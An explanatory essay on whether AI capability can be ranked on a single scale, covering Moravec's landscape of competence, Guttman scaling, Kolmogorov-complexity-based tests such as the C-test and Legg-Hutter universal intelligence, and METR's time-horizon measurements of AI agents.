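# Can AI capability be ranked on one scale? How a ranking of problem difficulty would work

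## What a single ranking of problems claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work for which people use intelligence, such as translating a text, writing software or playing chess. People who build, buy or regulate these systems often compare their capability using a single figure, such as a test score, a place in a league table or a point on a graph with intelligence on the vertical axis. These comparisons assume that systems can be ranked from less to more capable. They also tend to assume that problems can be ranked from easier to harder, so that a system able to solve a hard problem can also solve the easier ones.

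"Problem" here means anything that someone can give a system to do and then judge, from a test question to a project of several weeks. A *single ranking* orders problems so that a system that can solve one can also solve every easier one, either without exception or on average. If a single ranking exists, someone who knows the hardest problem a system can solve can infer a great deal about what else it can do, and something about what its successor will do next. The rival view is that systems have several separate abilities, or *dimensions*, and that any of these can be high while the others are low. The best description of a system is then a *capability profile*, a list of scores that are not combined into a total, and success at mathematics may reveal very little about how the same system would run a laboratory.

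### Goals and their complexity

The definition of intelligence is one obvious place to look for an order. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". This is deliberately broad, since understanding, learning and solving problems are all goals that a person or a machine might have.

The word "complex" is too vague to turn Tegmark's definition into a scale on which systems that accomplish more complex goals rank as more intelligent. It gives no method for deciding which of two demanding goals is more complex. Tegmark does not use it to build such a scale. He chose a vague word because ability comes by degrees (he mentions toddlers who can speak ten words, or five hundred) and he saw little point in drawing a line between what is intelligent and what is not.

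Tegmark himself concludes that because there are many possible goals, there are many possible types of intelligence, and that one number such as an IQ makes no sense for humans, animals or machines. He sees no sensible answer to whether a program that can only play chess is more intelligent than one that can only play Go. He does allow that a third program is more intelligent than both if it is at least as good at every goal and strictly better at one or more. This relation is called *dominance*. Suppose the chess program scores 90 at chess and 0 at Go, the Go program scores 0 at chess and 90 at Go, and the third program scores 95 at chess and 90 at Go. The third program dominates the other two, which remain unranked against each other. Proving that Go is the harder game would not rank them, because a ranking with Go above chess would wrongly imply that the Go program can play chess.

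### The landscape of human competence

A few pages later, the same chapter presents a picture that seems to suggest the opposite, with every kind of work on one vertical scale. The picture originated in robotics. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests comparatively easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, reprints the passage, which is the source of what people now call Moravec's paradox.

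A decade later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, turned this observation into a "landscape of human competence" in which the places are kinds of work. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. It began to cover the lowlands around the middle of the twentieth century, when machines displaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, it had reached the foothills. Moravec expected that, at that rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century.

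Height means slightly different things in the two versions. Moravec puts people on the mountaintops because humans are strong in whatever long mattered for survival, so his peaks mainly mark what humans are good at. In the caption to his drawing of the map, Tegmark defines elevation as how hard a task is for computers and sea level as what computers can do, so his is the version that ranks problems. He also forecasts that once the water reaches AI design, one of the places on the map, machines can improve machines and the sea may rise much faster. What machines can already do by then depends on which places lie lower than AI design.

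A single ranking can describe a machine that plays superb chess and cannot climb stairs. Suppose arithmetic has a height of 10, chess 40 and walking 80, and the water stands at 50. Arithmetic and chess are under water and walking is dry, so one number accounts for all three results. Because a single water level produces a very uneven profile on hilly ground, dry peaks do not show that AI has many dimensions, although people often take them as evidence that it does. The picture fails only if the water covers a higher peak before a lower one, as it would if a machine could walk but not play chess.

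Moravec argues for a single water level on the grounds that computers are universal machines whose potential extends uniformly over all tasks. This draws on Alan Turing's proof that any computer with a certain minimum set of operations can, given enough time and memory, do whatever any other computer can do. But Turing's theorem is about the programs that a computer could run, and an AI system is one particular program. Tegmark notes that Deep Blue, for example, could not beat a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. So the sea in this picture represents all machines taken together, with the best program available for each task, rather than any one system.

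### Why height needs a measure of its own

The easiest way to rank problems by difficulty is to look at the order in which machines solve them. Machines could do arithmetic decades before they could play chess well, so chess ranks as harder. But if difficulty is defined by that order, the claim that machines solve easier problems first is true by definition and can't be used to predict which problems they will solve next.

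This version requires little. Unless abilities get lost, a list of everything that any machine has ever done as well as a person can only grow, so each year's list contains the one before. If engineers had picked their projects by drawing lots and had succeeded at each in turn, their history would also look like a rising sea.

Computer vision illustrates this circularity. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay by Moravec from the 1970s, put seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning among the most difficult tasks to automate. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, a method in which large networks of simple units learn from examples, sharply improved object recognition. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that people then stopped citing vision as the standard hard problem. A defender of the landscape can answer that vision was a lower hill than it looked, and perhaps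 it was, but they could have said the same about folding laundry if robots had learned to do that first.

Somebody therefore has to set the heights in advance, without relying on the order in which AI reaches them. People do this badly by judgement alone. Moravec and Tegmark drew the same landscape but disagreed about its highest points. Moravec's were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, while Tegmark's include science and art, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book.

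Moravec had a better candidate, computing power, which he measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). From his experience with machine vision, he estimated that 1 MIPS suffices to track a white line, 10 to follow complex grey patches, 100 to follow a road, 1,000 for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 to find solid objects in clutter. He estimated human performance overall at 100 million MIPS by putting the retina's work at 1,000 MIPS and scaling up to the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large. Such ratings are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. If a machine with 10 MIPS solved a problem rated at 10,000 while one rated at 100 remained unsolved, that would be evidence against the ranking.

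Moravec's main check on his estimate of the brain's computing power was chess, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep Blue matched Kasparov with chess hardware worth about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec counted this as support because Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. That figure was not based on a separate measurement of efficiency. If the machine had won with a tenth of the power, an assumed efficiency of one three-hundredth would have fit the estimate just as well, and the difficulty of chess would still have been inferred from the computing power of the machine that won.

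The economist Robin Hanson raised a different difficulty in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He noted that progress had tracked computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but that many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processing speed was the bottleneck. They chose problems where they thought the bottleneck was how much a program knew, and there is no particular reason to expect ability on such problems to improve with hardware. Moravec answered that human intuition needs enormous amounts of both computation and accumulated knowledge, and that computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

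His answer implicitly concedes that capability has two dimensions. If some problems require mostly computation and others mostly knowledge, a fast machine with little knowledge and a slow one with a lot will solve different problems, and neither will rank above the other. A single water level can describe AI capability only if computation and knowledge rise together from one system to the next. This may well happen, but it would be a result of how people build systems, and it could change.

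### Nested sets of solved problems

One can test for a single order without knowing in advance how hard each problem is, by checking whether the results of individual systems fit together. If they fit exactly, they form a *Guttman scale*, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, who developed it in the 1940s for questionnaires about attitudes. In such a scale the sets of solved problems are nested, which means that for any two systems, one has solved everything the other has solved, and possibly more.

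Here are five invented systems and four problems.

| System | Multiplication | Chess | Translation | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | failed | failed | failed |
| B | solved | solved | failed | failed |
| C | solved | solved | solved | failed |
| D | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| E | solved | failed | solved | failed |

Systems A to D form a perfect scale. Each solves everything the one above it solves plus one more problem, so the number of problems a system solves determines its whole row. For example, a system with two successes has solved multiplication and chess. A fixed order permits only five of the 16 possible rows of successes and failures on four problems, and only 11 of the 1,024 possible rows on ten.

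System E breaks the pattern, since it translates but cannot play chess. But if a tester had seen only A, C, D and E, E would look odd only because of the order of the tester's columns. With translation before chess, the four sets nest again: multiplication; multiplication and translation; those two and chess; all four. So one surprising result may show only that someone ranked two problems in the wrong order of difficulty.

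No order of the problems fits both B and E. B solves chess but fails translation, so chess would have to be easier, while E's results require the reverse. Any two systems with opposite results on the same two problems rule out a single ranking, however many other systems agree. If no two systems in a table conflict in this way, the sets of problems they solve are nested. Ranking the problems by how many systems solved them then gives an order that fits every row, with ties where two problems have the same record.

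By this standard, the exact claim is false if it covers everything that can solve problems. Tegmark's chess program and Go program form a crossing. So do Deep Blue and the four-year-old, since the child wins at tic-tac-toe but would lose at chess to Kasparov, whom Deep Blue beat. Anyone defending an exact order has to restrict the claim to a class of systems, such as general-purpose language models.

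Some complaints about one-line graphs are weaker against a ranking that covers only AI models. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401, though the same model could write Python code and use dozens of languages. Plenty of people can count out 269 words but cannot program, so the model and those people form a crossing, in which each can do something the other cannot. This is a valid objection to graphs that put humans and AI on one line, but not to a ranking of AI models alone, because hitting an exact word count might have been harder for those models than writing Python. Refuting that would require a second model that counts correctly and cannot program.

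The choice of problems can also decide the result. AI as Normal Technology mentions tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that neither can do so far, such as reading undeciphered ancient scripts. A table with only these two kinds of task would nest for any set of competent systems, so the nesting wouldn't be evidence for a single ranking. Crossings can appear only among problems that some systems solve and others don't. Even there, a single crossing may be luck, because a system can fail a problem it solved before. Probabilistic models of difficulty exist largely to account for this inconsistency.

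### An exact order, an order on average, a convenient summary

Most people who put AI systems on one scale mean something looser than perfect nesting, in which a higher-ranked system solves every problem that a lower-ranked one solves. Arguments go wrong when one side defends a loose claim and the other attacks the strict one.

An *order on average* allows exceptions on individual problems. For example, if a large number of problems are sorted by difficulty, system X might solve 90% of the easy ones, 60% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones, while system Y solves 70%, 35% and 5%. X leads in every group, and both do worse as the problems get harder. But if their failures on the easy problems are independent of each other, then out of every 100 easy problems, Y will solve about 7 that X fails (70% of 10%), and X will solve about 27 that Y fails (90% of 30%). The order on average still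 holds despite those 7 exceptions, which would rule out an exact order.

An average order is false if two systems' success rates put the problems in different orders. Suppose X solves 80% of a large set of software problems and 40% of a large set of image problems, while Y solves 40% of the software problems and 80% of the image problems. The sets are too large for luck to explain the difference. Image problems are harder for X and software problems are harder for Y, so neither kind is harder for both.

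Calling a single scale a *convenient summary* is an even weaker claim. Anyone can average a system's results on several *benchmarks* (fixed sets of problems, each with a scoring rule). This average exists however many dimensions capability has, so its existence is not evidence for a single scale. Scores of 90 and 10 on two benchmarks have the same average as scores of 50 and 50. A summary can only be more or less useful, and a fair test of its usefulness is whether a number computed from some benchmarks predicts the scores on others.

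One-line graphs are often defended as useful summaries. In reply to Expertium, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that such graphs can teach something useful, although readers may misinterpret them, as they do many diagrams. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* grants that intelligence has many dimensions and that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in some very specific ways, but argues that past a certain point this stops mattering, since the survival of chimpanzees depends on what humans allow. That seems right for a gap that wide, but it helps little in choosing between two models of similar strength or predicting which problem will be solved next.

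In ordinary conversation, people treat a summary of a model's ability as an exact order of problems. When a model gets a high overall score or solves a famous mathematics problem, they conclude that it can certainly handle a tax return. That conclusion requires an order with few exceptions, and neither the score nor the solved problem shows that one exists. Critics make the opposite mistake when they cite one silly error as proof that there is no scale.

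### Order and distance

Even a perfect Guttman scale gives only the order of items, not the distances between them. In the table above, chess comes after multiplication and laundry after translation, but the results don't show how big either step is. Numbering the problems 1, 2, 50, 51 fits the data as well as 1, 2, 3, 4. A scale that shows only which of two things is greater is an *ordinal scale*. On an *interval scale*, the differences also have meaning. For example, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for lengths or hours. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced these distinctions in 1946.

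The type of scale matters for AI because the best-known graphs of progress have differently shaped curves. One plots the *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another plots the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the index has risen closer to a straight line. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither really measures AI capability. The essay favours an interval scale, or ideally a ratio scale, for that purpose, but doesn't offer one.

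Suppose three successive systems have time horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. The gains are 3 hours and then 12, but each is two doublings, so progress is speeding up if measured in hours and steady if measured in doublings. The order of the systems is the same either way. Hours form a ratio scale, but they measure the length of a task, and nobody has shown that a task twice as long takes twice the ability.

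Distances between scores can be meaningful within a single activity. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* counts Elo ratings, the system used in chess, among measures that are crisp because the score is intrinsic to the activity. A gap of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76% for the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win, whether both players are beginners or masters. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, charts computer chess rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, and the slope of that line is therefore a meaningful rate of improvement. But 200 points in chess can't be converted into an equivalent improvement in translation, and without such conversions a scale for all problems gives an order at best. An order is enough to forecast which problem machines will solve next, but forecasting when they will solve it also requires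 distances.

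## Defining difficulty by complexity

Moravec wanted to set the heights of his landscape by computing power, but he had to take the figure for chess from the machine that won. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures information by the length of programs, promises a way to calculate a problem's difficulty from the problem itself, before any person or machine has tried it.

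### The shortest program

The basic quantity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, or K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object and then stops. A million alternating ones and zeros have a low K, because a program that prints "10" half a million times is short. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the record itself.

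K has two faults as a measure of difficulty. First, no algorithm can compute it in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Second, K ignores running time. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) mentions a simple program that outputs the digits of π. The digits have a low K but look random to anyone who doesn't know where they come from.

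The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant, Kt, that adds the logarithm (to base 2) of a program's running time to its length. Suppose three programs print the same string. The first is 40 bits long and takes 16 steps, for a total of 40 + 4 = 44. The second is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. The third is only 12 bits long but takes 2^30 steps (about a billion), for a total of 12 + 30 = 42. If no other program is shorter or has a lower total, the string's K is 12 and its Kt is 30.

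The logarithm comes from a procedure called universal search, which runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A program of 20 bits that needs 1,024 steps finishes after at most about 2 to the power 30 steps in total, and 30 is its Kt. Each extra point of Kt doubles the time the search may need. Kt is also computable, because once one program has produced the string, only finitely many others could give a lower value, and each needs to be run for only a limited number of steps.

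### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado based an intelligence test on Kt in 1998. The questions in their *C-test* are letter series like those in IQ tests, and the task is to give the next letter. They generated the series with programs in a very small programming language, enumerated programs to find the simplest one behind each series, and used that program's Kt as the difficulty of the question.

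The series a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12. It alternates between a sequence that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

The test includes a series only if no rival program of similar length predicts a different next letter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this condition. The next letter is c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but d if a appears once and every later letter appears twice. Both rules are about equally simple, so the series has no single right answer.

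The designers gave the test to people who also took a conventional IQ test. Success fell as Kt rose, and people's scores correlated with their IQ results, though Hernández-Orallo (2014) calls these results preliminary in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*. His graph plots the eight levels from 7 to 14. Hardly anyone solved the series at the top level, and the bottom level did little to separate people. So Kt, which is calculated without any data from people, predicted what they would find hard, at least for letter series.

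The next step was to give the C-test to machines. Before that happened, other researchers showed that a specialised program could score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test could not capture all of intelligence. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) explains that such a program, if limited to arithmetic and geometric series, can continue aaaaaaa but not aacaeag. Its success depends on whether a series belongs to a family it can handle, so two programs that handle different families would form a crossing.

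### One number for any agent

The C-test is also static, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, since nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that covers acting as well as predicting. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is close to Tegmark's definition by complex goals. Unlike Tegmark, they turn it into a formula:

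Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives actions and returns observations and rewards. A goal is whatever the environment rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
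- K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their environments is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5 if the maximum total reward is 1. The formula multiplies this by the game's weight and adds the result to the agent's weighted rewards from all the other environments.

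The sum is between 0 and 1, because no reward exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. It therefore places every agent on one line, including the chess program and the Go program that dominance leaves unranked. But like an average of benchmark scores, the sum is not evidence that capability has a single scale. An agent with a high total may still fail in simple environments while succeeding in complex ones. K(μ) orders the environments, but the formula uses it only to set weights.

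The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The objection is serious because even if simple hypotheses are the best guesses about an unknown world, it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds should count for most of a test score.

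Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that roughly 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 or less, would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving about 5% for all the more complex ones. They add that a genius who is not very good at simple things would score badly.

### Why equal weights fail

Infinitely many environments can't all be given the same positive weight, though that might look fairer, because the weights would not add up to a finite total. Equal weighting is useless even with finitely many problems. In the best-known *no-free-lunch theorems*, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged equally over all possible problems of certain kinds.

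For example, suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible three-digit sequences, and each opening pair is followed by 0 in one and by 1 in another. Whatever rule the program follows, it is right in exactly four of the eight, so "repeat the last digit" does no better than "guess the opposite of the last digit".

Now suppose 000 and 111 each have a weight of one quarter, and the other six sequences each have a weight of one twelfth. Repeating the last digit succeeds on 000, 111, 011 and 100, so it scores two thirds. The opposite rule also succeeds on four sequences, but it scores only one third because their weights are smaller.

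The theorems therefore rule out a ranking of systems that weights all problems equally. They matter less for a ranking based on the problems people meet, because the world is full of regularities and most of the "possible problems" in the theorems have none. The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula because it gives simple environments more weight, but the resulting ranking depends heavily on which weights are chosen.

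### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is always relative to a *reference machine*, the computer or language that runs the programs. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Changing the reference machine therefore changes an object's K by at most a constant, which is the same for every object.

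This bound helps when differences in complexity are large. Suppose the constant is 100 bits, so two machines' values for the same object differ by at most 100. If one machine gives two objects values of 50 and 300, another can give the first at most 150 and the second at least 200, so the order stays the same. But another machine could easily reverse the order of two letter series rated 9 and 12.

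The weights are even more sensitive to the choice of reference machine, because ten extra bits of complexity divide a weight by 1,024. Here are two invented agents in three environments, with weights from two reference machines.

| Environment | Weight, machine M | Weight, machine N | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
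| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine M, agent A scores about 0.56 and agent B about 0.39. On machine N, A scores about 0.26 and B about 0.61. The agents behave identically in both cases, and the length of any program differs by at most two bits between the machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose that in one environment, a particular first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight, so that every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move. They prove that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that the score is entirely subjective, although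 Hutter is one of the measure's two inventors.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would justify excluding them. Requiring a short translation to and from a standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard. Markus Müller looked for machines that others would tend to simulate easily, but found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist.

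### Statement, solution and search

A ranking by the complexity of the statement would place Fermat's Last Theorem among the easy problems. The theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote down this one-line statement around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, with one part written jointly with Richard Taylor. The proof takes up more than a hundred pages and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics.

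Ranking by the K of the solution also fails, because a proof that is hard to find can still have a low K. A short program can go through all possible texts in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first valid proof of the theorem. The program contains little more than the statement, the axioms and a proof checker, so the proof it finds has a low K. But the program would never finish in practice. If the shortest formal proof had ten million bits, it might have to check about 2 to the power ten million texts.

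Kt includes the logarithm of the search's running time, which adds about ten million bits, so searching for the proof gives no lower a value than writing it out from the start. A lower value would require a shortcut, such as a mathematical idea that narrows the search.

The complexity of a problem's statement, the complexity of its solution, and the complexity of the search for that solution are different quantities. They are nearly the same in the C-test, because the program that generates a series is also the pattern that the test-taker has to find. They can differ greatly in Legg and Hutter's formula, because K(μ) measures the complexity of the environment, which has little to do with how to succeed in it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that behaves without any pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats those steps forever. Its K is high because a program has to store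 all 1,000 steps, but an agent with a large memory can record them.

In 2014, Hernández-Orallo proposed measuring a problem's difficulty as the length of the shortest agent that performs acceptably on it. An 80-bit agent therefore cannot perform acceptably on any problem with a difficulty above 80, because if it did, the problem's difficulty would be at most 80. This limit hardly constrains a language model that takes up billions of bits, and a very long agent can still fail at an easy problem.

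The search is the best of the three for ranking goals by how hard they are to accomplish. Someone pursuing a goal must find a method that works, and how hard that is depends on what they already know. Universal search starts without the three and a half centuries of mathematics that Wiles could build on. A useful measure would have to count the search that remains given a particular stock of knowledge, which makes the choice of reference machine even more important.

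### A language model as the reference machine

Since the C-test, defenders have used Kt to get around uncomputability, but Kt takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the C-test had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. They instead sampled programs at random and used them directly as environments. As a result, they know the length of only one program for each environment, and it may not be the shortest. Hernández-Orallo replies that the computation is acceptable because it falls on the test's designers, and a few well-graded questions are better than thousands of useless ones.

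Defenders of this approach disagree about the reference machine. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for AI models that is meant to be independent of human questions and expected answers. Hernández-Orallo objects that the test consists mostly of binary sequences, treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and doesn't exclude rival continuations. His new version of the C-test instead uses a language model as the reference machine, so that human knowledge is part of the scale.

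In this version, a "program" is a hint in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length measures how improbable the words are under the model, given the part of the series already shown. If a hint has three words with probabilities of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/2, its length is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 bits. If the model then processes 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach the right continuation, the running time adds log₂(1,024) = 10, for a total of 17. A series like 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 needs no hint, so only the running time counts.

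The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards. Another model generated 151 series, and 51 passed checks that they were consistent, had no close rival, and could be continued by the reference model with a suitable hint. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models. The rank correlation between Kt and average success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that average success fell with every increase in Kt. For each of the ten stronger models, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.75. The abilities he derived correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the ten models with both scores.

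These are good results for a scale that doesn't use the test-takers' answers, but they support the theory less than they seem to. Leaving out the running time, the part that connects Kt to search, changed the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. A much cruder measure, how improbable the visible part of the series is under the reference model, had a correlation of −0.68 without any search for a hint. All 51 problems were sequences, so the experiment can't show whether the scale would correctly order different kinds of tasks, such as proving a theorem, filling in a tax return and doing laundry.

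Hernández-Orallo claims that his measure of difficulty is a ratio scale with bits as its unit. The method's main attraction is that it can rate problems that no current system solves. The hardest series is rated at 380 bits, while the strongest of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, falls below a one-in-three success rate at about 190 bits on his fitted curve. But although each extra bit doubles the work of a universal search guided by Qwen3-14B, nobody has shown that it does the same for GPT-5.6 Sol or for a person.

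The values also depend on the reference model. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, could certify only 32 series. For series that both models could rate, its values were generally higher, because many hints that worked for the larger model failed on the smaller one. Hernández-Orallo keeps each reference model frozen so that its scale does not change. A difficulty of 100 bits on this scale means 100 bits away from Qwen3-14B's existing knowledge and abilities, so the definition relies on a solver, which the original aim was to avoid.

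## Measuring difficulty by human time and judgement

People, rather than a language model, can serve as the reference for difficulty. They can attempt almost anything an AI system might do, and everybody understands measurements of working time. Tasks can be ranked by how long they take people, with a four-hour task above a one-hour task, before any AI system has tried them.

### From working time to time horizon

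METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, built the best-known scale of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another, by working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

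To get these times, METR timed skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so three successes in 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

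p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

- p is the model's chance of success, so the left side is the odds of success.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled human.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. If t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1.
- β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Plotted against the logarithm of human time, p follows a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 1 to near 0. Suppose a model has these results:

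| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Making the task four times as long divides the odds by four, so β is 1. The 50% time horizon is one hour and the 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. The curve also predicts success rates for lengths missing from the table, such as 67% for half-hour tasks and 11% for eight-hour tasks. Real results never fit this neatly, so fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that come closest.

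A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The model itself may finish in minutes, because the calculation ignores the time the AI takes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50% success.

The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. By February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

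### Why longer tasks might be harder

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's tasks but objects to measuring their difficulty by human time. One task is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took nearly 24 hours on average. That is a lot of work, but the time a task takes may not show how difficult it is. A person could also spend 24 hours adding up columns of figures, and a short proof may depend on an idea that few people would ever have.

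One possible defence of measuring difficulty by human time is that longer tasks give a system more opportunities to fail. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. With a half-life of one hour, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

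This model predicts that the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. With a half-life of one hour, for example, success is 80% at about 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues measured a larger ratio, of four to six, which means that success falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts. This would happen if tasks of the same length varied in difficulty, with some offering many chances for error and others being routine, because an AI would then fail some short tasks and complete some long ones.

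Ord also mentions exceptions in both directions. AI systems fail at some spatial or simple physics puzzles that people solve quickly, and they quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

### Tasks of equal length

Human time predicted success well across METR's original tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that its logarithm accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and over that range even a crude measure will separate easy tasks from hard ones. Predicting which of two tasks of similar length a model will fail is a harder test.

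Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which more accurately predicted results they had left out of the fitting. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If one task takes a person 3 minutes and another takes 25, the times are little help in predicting which one the models will fail more often. For the same reason, equal steps on a time-horizon chart need not be equal gains in ability.

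How people spent those minutes may be part of the explanation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. One task could therefore take twice as long as another merely because its instructions are longer.

A small experiment with METR's own software shows how much tasks of equal length can differ. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real problems from one of their code repositories. The repository's maintainers solved three of them in five minutes each. Skilled outside contractors who had never worked on that code attempted the same three (one in a slightly different version). The AI scores are averages over several runs, where 1 means a maintainer would accept the solution unchanged.

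| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers, who only had to write comments in ten files, but both models in the table failed it every time. All three problems have the same measured length, yet their scores range from 0 to 1. Three problems are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

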